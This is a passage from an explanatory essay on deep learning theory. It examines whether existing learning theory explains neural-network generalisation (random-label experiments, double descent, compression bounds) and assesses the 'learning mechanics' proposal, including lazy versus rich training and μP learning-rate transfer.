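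That dispute ended with separate names for quantities that people could already calculate, so this comparison doesn't show that interpretability needs an entirely new framework. A better test would be to decompose the same language model by two methods based on different principles and see whether they find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces with the items in transcoders for accuracy, sparsity and ease of interpretation. If the two methods produce parts that are equally easy to interpret but divide the model in incompatible ways, we won't be able to decide which division to believe with better tools alone.

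## Whether generalisation calls for new concepts

The term "feature" causes trouble partly because researchers have never agreed on a definition. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, has had exact definitions for its terms for decades, and its central subject is generalisation. It provides a different test of the argument's third premise, because clear concepts can still fail to explain what people want to know.

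### Why a flexible model should fail

A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the chance that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error.

The gap arises because training selects a classifier for its success on the training data. Suppose that 10,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. About ten of them will get every toss right, but they will do no better than anyone else on the eleventh. A training procedure that picks the best of many classifiers may likewise pick one that was merely lucky. With M classifiers to choose from and n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

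gap ≤ √((log M + log 1/δ)/(2n))

The logarithms are natural. For a million classifiers, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. But a network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible settings, so the formula gives a bound of 19. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is useless.

Counting settings overstates the problem because many settings produce the same function. Classical theory therefore measures a model's capacity, which is its flexibility in fitting any data. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that the model can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide the corners of a triangle into two groups in all eight ways, but it can't do the same for any set of four points. For example, it can't separate one pair of opposite corners of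 a square from the other pair. Its VC dimension is therefore 3. Capacity also differs from the number of parameters. A model that answers yes or no by the sign of sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a model is guaranteed a small gap between training error and true error, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its capacity is finite. Lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee. However, a model with too little capacity misses real patterns, while one with too much overfits, meaning that it also fits the accidents of the training data. As capacity grows, the true error should therefore fall and then rise again in a U shape. For this reason, a standard textbook warned that a model with no training error will typically generalise poorly. The usual remedy was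 regularisation, which gives up some fit to the training data in return for a simpler solution.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this account in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. A frog might now be labelled a truck, and the labels no longer had any real relationship to the images. They then trained several standard networks without regularisation, using the same hyperparameters as for the true labels.

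| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | true | 100 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | true | 100 | 76.07 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | true | 100 | 50.51 |
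| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | random | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than usual. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.20 percent of the random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 0.11 percent, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same design reached 59.80 percent accuracy on new images.

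These results rule out explanations of generalisation that rely on a bound determined only by the network and the training method. Such a bound must be the same for true and random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy, so the bound cannot be lower than that, even though the gap with true labels was only 14 points. Bounds based on VC dimension fail for this reason, as do those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model can fit random labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, also ignores the labels.

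In these experiments, gradient descent found solutions that memorised random labels. This counts against defending the classical picture on the grounds that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can represent. Regularisation could not be the main cause of generalisation either, because turning it off lowered the small Inception network's accuracy on new images only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent.

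Zhang and colleagues called this a conceptual challenge to learning theory, and wrote that nobody had found a precise measure by which such enormous models are simple. Many researchers agreed. In *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020), the physicist Lenka Zdeborová cited their work as evidence that classical learning theory could not explain how networks behave. She compared the situation to physics just before quantum mechanics, when experiments had produced results that no existing theory could explain. The statistician Leo Breiman had already asked in 1995 why networks with so many parameters don't overfit.

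Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiments did not contradict any theorem. The classical guarantee covers every possible source of data, including random labels, but a network without that guarantee can still generalise well from the kinds of data people use. The classical concepts were therefore correct but didn't apply, which left open whether other existing concepts did.

### A preference instead of a limit

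Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that understanding deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation. The classical approach is to limit the solutions a model can represent. Wilson proposes instead that a model should be able to represent almost anything but prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

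For example, the curve y = w₁x + w₂x² passes through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so infinitely many choices of w₁ and w₂ fit perfectly. If we choose the one with the smallest penalty w₁² + 10w₂², we get w₁ = 0.91 and w₂ = 0.09, which is nearly a straight line. If we then add the point (2, 4), the only perfect fit is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which is a parabola. A rule that allowed only straight lines would have excluded this fit, whereas the penalty only makes us prefer straighter curves among those that fit the data.

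Wilson does the same with a polynomial of degree 150, penalising higher powers of x more heavily. The model fits both simple and complicated patterns reasonably well, and it can fit pure noise perfectly. It therefore behaves much like the networks in the random-label experiments, although it is an ordinary statistical model that is easy to program. In another comparison, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of training data.

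He also reproduces a version of the image experiment in which only some labels are wrong. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between examples, fitted all the CIFAR-10 training labels, right and wrong. Its accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of wrong labels rose, much as a neural network's does. Researchers call this ability to fit noise without much harm "benign overfitting", and these examples show that it isn't specific to deep learning.

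### Double descent

The other well-known anomaly appears when a model keeps growing after it can already fit all its training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained a simple model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model's output was a weighted sum of random features of each image, and training set only the weights. As the number of features grew, the error on new images fell and then rose, as the classical picture predicts. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit the data exactly, where the model was useless as a classifier. With still more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. This second fall gives the pattern its name, double descent.

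A much smaller example shows why the peak occurs. Suppose there is one training example, whose correct output is 1, and the model has one feature, whose value for that example is 0.1. The coefficient has to be 10, and an error of 0.1 in the recorded output would change it by 1. If we add a second feature with the value 1 and choose the coefficients that fit the example with the smallest sum of squares, they are about 0.10 and 0.99, and the same error changes neither by more than 0.1. At the peak, only one set of coefficients fits the data, even if they are extreme, while extra features make it possible to choose a fit with smaller coefficients.

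In models like this one, gradient descent makes that choice without an explicit penalty. If the coefficients start at zero, each step adds multiples of the training examples' features to them. Zhang and colleagues show that the only perfect fit reachable this way is the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

Belkin and colleagues found double descent in small neural networks and also in random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. Wilson traces the phenomenon back to at least 1989. It was new to most deep learning researchers, but explaining it took only linear algebra that statisticians already knew.

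Its practical importance is also doubtful. Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that there is little evidence that double descent and several similar puzzles occur in real applications. Many language models have too few parameters to memorise their training text. When a model trains on each passage only once, its training loss is computed on text it hasn't yet learned from, so a large gap between training and test loss is unlikely to develop.

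The preference for small coefficients can't be the whole explanation, even in simple models. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, a standard way of preprocessing the images cut the error on new images from 1.2 to 0.6 percent. But it also made the coefficients of the smallest perfect fit larger overall, raising the square root of the sum of their squares from about 220 to 390.

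### A guarantee from compressed length

Wilson's more general measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest file that can store a solution. A small change to the bound for M classifiers, which treats them all alike, leads from this measure to a guarantee. Before seeing the data, we give each solution h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. We can then divide the permitted risk of failure, δ, among the solutions in proportion to their weights. This replaces log M in the bound with log(1/P(h)), so a solution with a large weight gets a tighter guarantee, however many others there are.

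If we give short files more weight than long ones, a solution whose compressed length is K bits satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((K log 2 + 2 log K + log 1/δ)/(2n))

The term 2 log K accounts for indicating where a file ends, and it hardly matters for large K. With a billion examples (n = 10⁹) and a solution that compresses to 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, the first term is 6.9 × 10⁷. Dividing by 2 × 10⁹ and taking the square root gives a gap of at most about 0.19. If the solution takes up 10¹⁰ bits, the bound is about 1.86, which is too large to be informative. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would require compressing the solution to about 36 kilobytes.

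The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a strong guarantee if it compresses well, and the same network can have none if it has memorised noise. In the random-label experiment, anyone who had the CIFAR-10 images and a network that had memorised their random labels could recover all 50,000 labels. On average, the network's file therefore can't be shorter than the information in the labels, which is about 166,000 bits. The bound is then at least 1.07, which is too large to guarantee anything. Compressed length therefore distinguishes the two cases, which VC dimension could not do.

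With true labels, the guarantees can be informative. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) used a refinement of this method to show that, with at least 95 percent probability, a network with millions of parameters had a true error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. The paper concluded that compression alone is enough to explain many of the ways networks generalise.

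Researchers later adapted such bounds to language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) obtained them by rounding each parameter so that it could be stored in fewer bits. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), bounds based on this kind of rounding are competitive only for small models trained for an unusually long time. The 2026 paper introduced a better compression method and applied it to models of various sizes, each trained once on 2 billion tokens. As the models grew, the new bounds improved along with the models' actual loss on new text.

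### Whether the bound is an explanation

A tight bound can still give the wrong reason for a network's success. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a bound from compressing a network applies to the compressed version and may not hold for the original. Compression also often adds training errors. *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that a bound on a compressed network may reflect the quality of the compression more than why the original network generalises. It also found that the complexity term in the 2022 bounds stayed almost flat as the training set grew. The bound therefore improves mainly because its formula divides by n, which reveals little about how more data changes what a network learns.

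Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the more basic objection that "simple" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a language, because a hypothesis can have a short description in one language and a long one in another. The bound is valid for any language chosen before seeing the data, but it is tight only if the solutions that fit the data are short in that language. Wilson answers that both neural networks and real-world data favour short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is a substantial assumption about the data, and that calling it Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations, makes it sound like a principle that needs no defence. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about image recognition, arguing that what matters is the fit between a function and the relevant features of images.

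This criticism is fair, but the bound is still useful because it reduces the mystery of generalisation to two narrower questions, why ordinary data have short solutions and why training finds them. Simon and colleagues are mainly concerned with the second. They accept that networks prefer simple functions and that learning may well be a kind of compression, but they reply that these accounts don't specify how the architecture and the training process bring this about, or what makes the compression more or less successful. They expect the answer to depend on particular properties of deep learning and natural data.

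Wilson partly agrees. He calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions, but he doubts that gradient descent is responsible for most of it. In his view, the parameter settings that fit the data and generalise well vastly outnumber those that fit and generalise badly, so almost any method of finding a fit would work. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones.

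Later work has made this claim harder to defend in its general form. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein attributed the earlier result to the way Chiang's team had set the starting weights and scaled the loss, and found that random guessing did worse than gradient descent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) then studied matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network reconstructs a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. They proved that guessing generalises worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than parameters drawn without looking at the data. They also proved that it improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. In their experiments, gradient descent did well in both cases.

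The amount of training data also matters. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how accuracy on new data is distributed among the weight settings that fit all the training data. On handwritten digits, a typical perfect fit to 30 training images had an accuracy of 28.5 percent on new images, compared with 58.7 percent for gradient descent. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the data grew, but with 600 images it was still between 5 and 14 percentage points in all six combinations of network and dataset. These networks are tiny by modern standards, so we can't infer from the results how large the advantage is in a language model, but they do make it unsafe to leave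 the training process out of an explanation of generalisation.

### What existing theory leaves open

Wilson's thesis is narrower than his title suggests. He says that deep learning is not fully understood, and he lists some things that do set neural networks apart, although he doesn't consider most of them entirely unique:

- **Representation learning.** Most statistical models combine fixed functions of the input, such as powers of x, while a neural network also learns which functions to combine. It can learn, for example, that two photographs of faces turned to the same angle are similar for the task, even if their pixels differ greatly.
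- **Universality.** A single design, the transformer, works for text, images and much else. A language model trained only to continue text can make competitive forecasts of a series of measurements.
- **Mode connectivity.** If engineers train the same network twice from different starting points, they can usually find a path between the two solutions along which the training loss stays close to zero. The networks along the path make different predictions on new examples, so they aren't just the same solution written in different ways.

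The third premise is false for the puzzle that made the random-label experiments famous. Existing theory explains how a model that can fit anything may still generalise, and why adding parameters can help. The confusion came largely from using "complexity" to mean both the range of solutions a model can represent and the length of the solution it finds. Mathematicians had been measuring both since the 1970s or earlier.

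The case for new concepts is stronger for questions about how networks learn. An engineer has to train a network before compressing it, so a generalisation bound based on compressed length can't predict, before training, which of two designs will do better. Unlike mass, compressed length depends on how it is measured, because different compression methods give different values and no general procedure can find the shortest possible file. Singular learning theory offers another measure of simplicity. Researchers can calculate how training comes to favour simple solutions in some solvable networks, but no one has done so for a large language model.

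The theory also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so it gives no guarantee about an unfamiliar request or a meaningless word that changes a chatbot's answer. A bound on the error also doesn't describe what the network has learned. Two networks with the same training error and the same compressed length have the same guarantee, even if one adds numbers by rotating points around a circle and the other uses a different method.

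## Learning mechanics: training described as motion

A guarantee based on compressed length applies to a network that has already been trained. Explaining how training produces that network requires a theory of how its parameters change from step to step. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues proposed the name "learning mechanics" for such a theory, which they think researchers have already begun to build. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, Daniel Kunin explained that training moves a model through the space of its possible parameters, and that physicists have spent centuries developing tools to describe motion.

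### What the proposal contains

The basic translation is as follows:

| Mechanics | Training |
|---|---|
| Position of a body | Values of all the parameters |
| Force | Gradient (with its sign reversed) |
| Potential energy | Loss |
| Rest at a low point of the potential | A trained network at a minimum of the loss |
| Interactions and outside constraints | Architecture, data, task and learning rule |

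The translation has some mathematical basis. A force of −∇V acts on a body with potential energy V, and gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction −∇L.

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that a theory of this kind is emerging, each with a parallel in physics:

| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some simplified cases have exact solutions | Deep linear networks | Hydrogen atom |
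| Very large systems become simpler | Networks of infinite width | Ideal gas law |
| Simple formulas relate overall measurements | Scaling laws | Kepler's and Ohm's laws |
| Theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters | Rules for adjusting the learning rate to the width | Reynolds number, which indicates whether flow in a pipe is smooth or turbulent |
| Different systems behave alike | Similar internal representations in differently designed networks | Different materials near a critical point |

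The last line is less settled than the table suggests, because the similarity between two networks' representations depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The resemblance to physics also comes partly from how the lines were chosen. Jamie Simon told Imbue that the five lines began as advice for newcomers to the field, such as looking for toy models and taking limits. Kunin added that the paper leaves out other approaches to deep learning theory. The list therefore shows that physicists' methods have had successes in deep learning, but not that they work better than the alternatives.

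The authors ask seven things of the finished theory:

- **Fundamental:** it should start from the rules of training and eventually derive any assumptions made along the way.
- **Mathematical:** it should make exact statements about quantities.
- **Predictive:** simple, repeatable experiments should support its claims.
- **Comprehensive:** it should cover training, internal representations and final weights in a single picture, without trying to describe every detail.
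- **Intuitive:** it should make deep learning less mysterious.
- **Useful:** it should reduce the tuning of hyperparameters, help people design datasets and support work on AI safety.
- **Humble:** it should state where it stops working.

Newton's mechanics would have had difficulty meeting some of these criteria in 1687, because Newton had no deeper account of gravity. None of the seven explicitly requires new concepts. A large collection of good derivations in existing mathematical terms might satisfy them all, so learning mechanics could succeed without confirming that deep learning needs a new conceptual framework.

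### A case with an exact solution

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how a linear network with one hidden layer learns. Such a network can't represent anything that a single linear layer couldn't, but its training is more complicated because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other.

Suppose the network has to learn two items, A and B, whose correct outputs are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). We can split this task into two components. The common component gives both items an output of (2, 2), and the difference component adds (0.5, −0.5) for A and (−0.5, 0.5) for B. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds such components for any table of inputs and outputs, and gives each a strength σ. Here the common component has strength 4 and the difference component has strength 1.

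If the starting weights line up with the components, the network learns each component independently. It represents a component by the product of two numbers, a for the weights into the hidden layer and b for the weights out of it. The product s = ab measures how much of the component the network has learned, and learning is complete when s = σ. For very small steps, gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(σ − s)

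τ db/dt = a(σ − s)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Apart from constants, these are the equations of the two-parameter network from the beginning, and a² − b² again stays constant. Since s = ab, its rate of change is b da/dt + a db/dt, so

τ ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s)

If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Then a² + b² = 2s, which leaves

τ ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

Learning is slow at first because s is small, speeds up, and slows down again as s approaches σ. The time it takes to go from a starting value s₀ to half strength is

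t = (τ/2σ) ln((σ − s₀)/s₀)

From s₀ = 0.001, the component with σ = 4 reaches half strength at 1.04τ, and the one with σ = 1 at 3.45τ. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is after about 1,040 and 3,450 passes through the data. We can also calculate what the network outputs for item A along the way:

| Time | Common component (final value 4) | Difference (final value 1) | Output for A |
|---|---|---|---|
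| 0.5τ | 0.05 | 0.003 | (0.03, 0.03) |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | (0.86, 0.85) |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | (2.03, 1.97) |
| 3.5τ | 4.00 | 0.52 | (2.26, 1.74) |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.96 | (2.48, 1.52) |

At 2τ the network has learned what the items share but hardly distinguishes between them. The total squared error has fallen from about 17 to about 1, and stays near that level for a while before falling again. Someone watching only the loss might think training had finished.

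The hidden layer causes this order. Without it, the same derivation gives τ ds/dt = σ − s, and both components reach half strength at about 0.69τ if they start from zero. The two networks can represent the same functions and have the same loss, so the difference must come from how they move during training. Smaller starting weights separate the stages further. With the hidden layer and s₀ = 0.000001, the two components reach half strength at 1.90τ and 6.91τ.

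The solution also predicts that a network with fewer hidden units than the task has components will end up learning only the strongest components. With a single hidden unit, it would give the same output, (2, 2), for both items.

Saxe and colleagues based their formula on strong assumptions, including uncorrelated inputs, tiny training steps and specially aligned starting weights. To see how much the alignment mattered, they simulated a linear network with small random starting weights. It had to learn 1,000 properties for each of 32 items, which were related like the branches of a family tree. The formula matched the simulated learning curves reasonably well. It also matched those of a network whose hidden units used the nonlinear function tanh, but the researchers warned that this agreement probably depends on the task. Later studies found that ordinary networks often learn simpler functions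 before complex ones, which fits the general pattern but doesn't test the formula.

### Lazy and rich training

Linear networks can't compute the nonlinear functions that make deep learning useful. Theorists can instead keep the nonlinear units and simplify the problem by letting their number grow without limit. Physicists derive the ideal gas law similarly, by describing infinitely many particles together instead of following each one.

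This limit has two versions, depending on how quickly the output weights shrink as the network widens. Suppose a hidden layer has 10,000 units and the output has to change by 1. If the output weights are about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, each unit's activation needs to change by only 0.01, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the output weights are about 1/10,000, each activation has to change by 1. As the width increases, the change per unit shrinks towards zero in the first case but stays the same in the second. Researchers call training "lazy" when the network's internal representations hardly change, and "rich" when they change substantially.

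Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that laziness depends on scale and can occur in almost any model with adjustable parameters, not only in very wide networks. Take a model with two parameters and the output

f = α(ab − 1)

Both parameters start at 1, so the output starts at 0, and we want it to be 1. If α = 1, the product ab has to rise to 2, and both parameters end at 1.41. If α = 100, the product only has to rise to 1.01, and both end at about 1.005. The slope of the output with respect to a is αb, which changes by 41 percent in the first case and by half a percent in the second. When the slopes barely change, we can treat them as fixed, and the model becomes an ordinary linear regression on the changes in its parameters.

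Chizat and colleagues also gave a number that can warn of laziness in advance:

κ = (distance from the target × curvature)/slope²

The slope and curvature are the sizes of the output's first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. In the example, κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100. Training will be lazy if κ is far below 1, though it may also be lazy when κ is larger. Like the Reynolds number, κ has no units and helps us identify the regime without solving the equations of motion. The researchers also proved that if the output starts at zero, then over a fixed training time the gap between the real model's output and the linear model's shrinks at least as fast as 1/α as α grows.

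Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with their version of a teacher-student experiment. A fixed "teacher" network with three hidden units supplies the correct outputs, and a "student" network with 200 hidden units learns to reproduce them. The student's output is multiplied by α. When α is 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the directions of the teacher's three units. When α is 30, the weights barely move, yet the loss still falls. The student can therefore match the training data without learning anything that resembles the teacher's structure.

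In the original experiments, Chizat and colleagues made training lazier by increasing the starting weights. With 100-dimensional inputs, the lazier student networks generalised worse. Image-recognition networks also lost accuracy when trained lazily, so lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning.

Theorists can solve the lazy regime much more completely than the rich one, and can predict how well lazy networks will do on new data. But the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs, because real networks learn which properties of the input matter. Lazy training may still be relevant in some cases, since there is recent evidence that language models stay close to it during fine-tuning.

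### A rule for learning rates

The theory of infinitely wide networks led to a rule that engineers use. A large language model is too expensive to train many times, so engineers want to find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one. But the best rate usually depends on the model's width.

To see why, consider a hidden unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, each of size about 1. Its starting weights are random, so most of the contributions cancel, and weights of about 1/√n give a sum of about 1. A training step moves the weights in directions related to the inputs, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. Adam, a variant of gradient descent common in language model training, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. The sum can therefore change by about n times the learning rate.

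With a learning rate of 0.001 and 256 inputs, this is a change of about 0.26. With 4,096 inputs, it is about 4.1, which is several times the unit's starting value. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.26. But we can't do this for the whole network, because the first layer's weights act on the original input, which doesn't grow when the model gets wider, so they would learn 16 times too slowly.

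The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, scales the initial weights and learning rate of each layer separately as the network gets wider. With Adam, the learning rate stays the same for the input weights but is inversely proportional to the width for the hidden and output weights. The output weights also start smaller than usual. Every layer can then keep learning as the width grows, without its activations exploding. μP gives the rich version of the infinite-width limit.

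Simon compared the method to testing a small model of a bridge before building the full-sized one. A bridge ten times as large may not behave like the model, because strength and weight change differently with size. The test is useful only if the engineer knows which ratios to keep the same, and μP specifies such ratios for networks.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested the rule on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of the language model GPT-3. The researchers tuned the hyperparameters on a model with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then used them to train the large model, which had a width of 4,096. Tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model. The large model's loss on held-out text was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. In a smaller test on translation, training failed completely when the researchers reused the small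 model's settings without μP.

The GPT-3 comparison has two flaws, which the researchers disclosed. The comparison model mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μP model stored its numbers more precisely because training had been unstable. Better hyperparameters may therefore not explain all of the difference in loss. The translation result and the small amount of compute needed for tuning are better evidence for the rule.

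The method spread widely. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used variants of it. The paper also notes that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4 and that the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP.

### How well the rule transfers

Recent tests support the rule for changes in width. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) examined networks that combine attention with state-space layers. Under the usual parametrisation, the best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 as the width grew, and reusing the smaller model's rate raised the loss by 1.1 to 8.7 percent. With μP, reusing the rate gave a slightly lower loss than retuning it under the usual parametrisation.

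The rule is less reliable when something other than width changes. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), it worked across widths in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but longer training needed a lower learning rate. The best rate was roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of the number of steps, so training for eight times as long would cut it by about half.

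*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that μP also did poorly on an image-recognition model much deeper than the one used for tuning. The researchers had switched datasets too, a change μP was never claimed to handle, so depth may not be the only cause. According to *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), an extended version of μP approximately preserves the best learning rate across both width and depth, including for newer optimisers. In one of the paper's tests, a competing extension failed to do this across depth.

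These are useful predictions, but Kosson and colleagues cast doubt on the usual explanation for them. They measured how much each training step changes a layer's output relative to the output's size, and split this into two factors:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio compares how strongly an update acts on the layer's inputs with how strongly the existing weights do. Under the assumptions behind μP, the ratio grows with the square root of the width. In a network 16 times as wide, the ratio should be 4 times as large, so the weights should change a quarter as much relative to their size.

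When the researchers trained language models, this held only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 regardless of width, and from then on networks of different widths needed equal relative changes in their weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, made these changes equal. In the long run, the relative change in the weights depends on the learning rate multiplied by the decay rate. In the version of weight decay that works best with μP, the decay rate rises by the same factor as the learning rate falls, so their product stays constant and weight decay eventually cancels μP's adjustment.

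Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP helps mainly by keeping the steps small early in training. Engineers often do this with a "warmup" period, and a stronger warmup reproduced most of the benefit. The researchers say the theory's assumption fails because the number of examples in each batch can be large compared with the network's width, whereas in the infinite-width limit the width is always much larger than the batch.

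*On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) adds to the doubt by showing that learning rates transferred reliably even with an optimiser that doesn't meet the usual assumptions of μP theory. The original explanation for a correct rule may therefore be partly wrong, as Carnot's explanation for his limit on steam engines was.

Even if the assumptions held, they would not fully explain why small models are useful for tuning. The small model must be wide enough that its best learning rate has nearly stopped changing with width, but its loss must still improve with width, or there would be no reason to train a larger model. *Tensor Programs V* called this a theoretical puzzle. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) makes the condition precise by defining transfer as "fast" when the penalty for using a small model's best settings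 shrinks more quickly with width than the gap in loss between small and large models. This definition specifies what to measure, but a full explanation must also show why real networks satisfy it. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) cites a proof that the best learning rate settles as width grows in deep linear networks, and describes longer training as a major remaining challenge.

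### Where the comparison with motion fails

Newton's second law relates force to acceleration, but gradient descent relates the gradient to velocity. Chizat and colleagues write the rule for very small steps as

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

whereas for a body of mass m with potential energy V, Newton's law gives

m d²x/dt² = −∇V(x)

Suppose the loss is ½w² and the potential energy is ½x², so both are shaped like a bowl. A body released at x = 1 gains speed, passes the bottom and climbs to x = −1 before returning. A parameter that starts at w = 1, by contrast, slows down as it nears zero and never passes it. The parameter has no inertia and would stop at once if the gradient vanished, which is more like how medieval scholars thought all bodies moved.

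The closest physical counterpart is a small bead sinking through honey, which resists so strongly that the bead's speed, not its acceleration, is proportional to the force. Engineers can add a kind of inertia to training by making each step depend partly on the previous one. If each step keeps 90 percent of the last one and the gradient drops to zero, the parameter coasts a further nine times the length of its last step. But the 90 percent is a hyperparameter that engineers choose, and they can't find it by examining the parameter the way physicists can measure the mass of a stone.

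Adam weakens the comparison further. It divides each gradient by the typical size of recent gradients, so doubling the loss function everywhere doubles the gradients but leaves the steps almost unchanged. In Newton's mechanics, doubling all forces doubles all accelerations. For most language models, the gradient therefore affects the direction of motion much more than its speed.

The choice of coordinates also matters more in deep learning than in classical mechanics. Lagrange's equations predict the same motion for a pendulum whether we describe it by its angle or its horizontal position, because they adjust to the choice. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't adjust, so in the earlier example, replacing one number s by a product ab changed the order in which the network learned, even though the possible functions and their losses stayed the same. A physicist would usually treat such a change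 as relabelling, but in deep learning it is part of the design.

Researchers know the exact update rule, so learning mechanics resembles statistical mechanics more than the study of planetary orbits. In statistical mechanics, physicists know how molecules move and look for quantities, such as temperature, that describe enormous numbers of them. Simon and colleagues include statistical mechanics among the fields they take as models, and the infinite-width limit is also closer to it.

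The data are the hardest part to translate. We could say that they help to shape the potential, but physicists can often write a potential with a few numbers, such as the mass of the sun and the distance to it, while the loss of a language model depends on trillions of tokens. In the linear network, the strengths σ summarise everything about the data that affects learning, and we can calculate them before training begins, but nobody knows a comparable summary for language.

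Simon and colleagues list this among the field's open problems and point to a few regularities that might help, including Zipf's law, by which word frequencies in a language follow a power law, and the layered structure that images and text both seem to have. Some people who responded to their paper in 2026 thought the missing theory is mainly one of data, because theories of training have become quite sophisticated but still explain little about the most advanced language models. Others replied that generalisation also depends on the network and how it learns, since a rock exposed to the same data would learn nothing. Neither side has a theory that could settle how much each factor contributes.

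### New concepts and borrowed ones

Most of the basic translation only renames familiar things. Calling the loss a potential doesn't change any prediction, because gradient descent was already a precise rule. The mathematics of the linear network is even older, and biologists use an equation of the same form for a population that grows until it runs out of room.

The distinction between lazy and rich training is a better candidate for a new concept. Simon and colleagues compare it to the difference between bending a material slightly, which leaves its atomic structure intact, and deforming it permanently. But the distinction has its own definition in terms of networks, and researchers can measure it by recording how far the weights or activations move, or by comparing the network's outputs with those of its linear approximation. The distinction also separated two situations that the term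 "infinite width" had covered.

The relative change in a layer's output may be another such quantity. Kosson and colleagues use it to compare networks of very different widths, as Newton used acceleration to compare the Moon with a stone. They found that learning rates transferred well between widths when this quantity stayed similar, but they admit that the link is a heuristic without guarantees.

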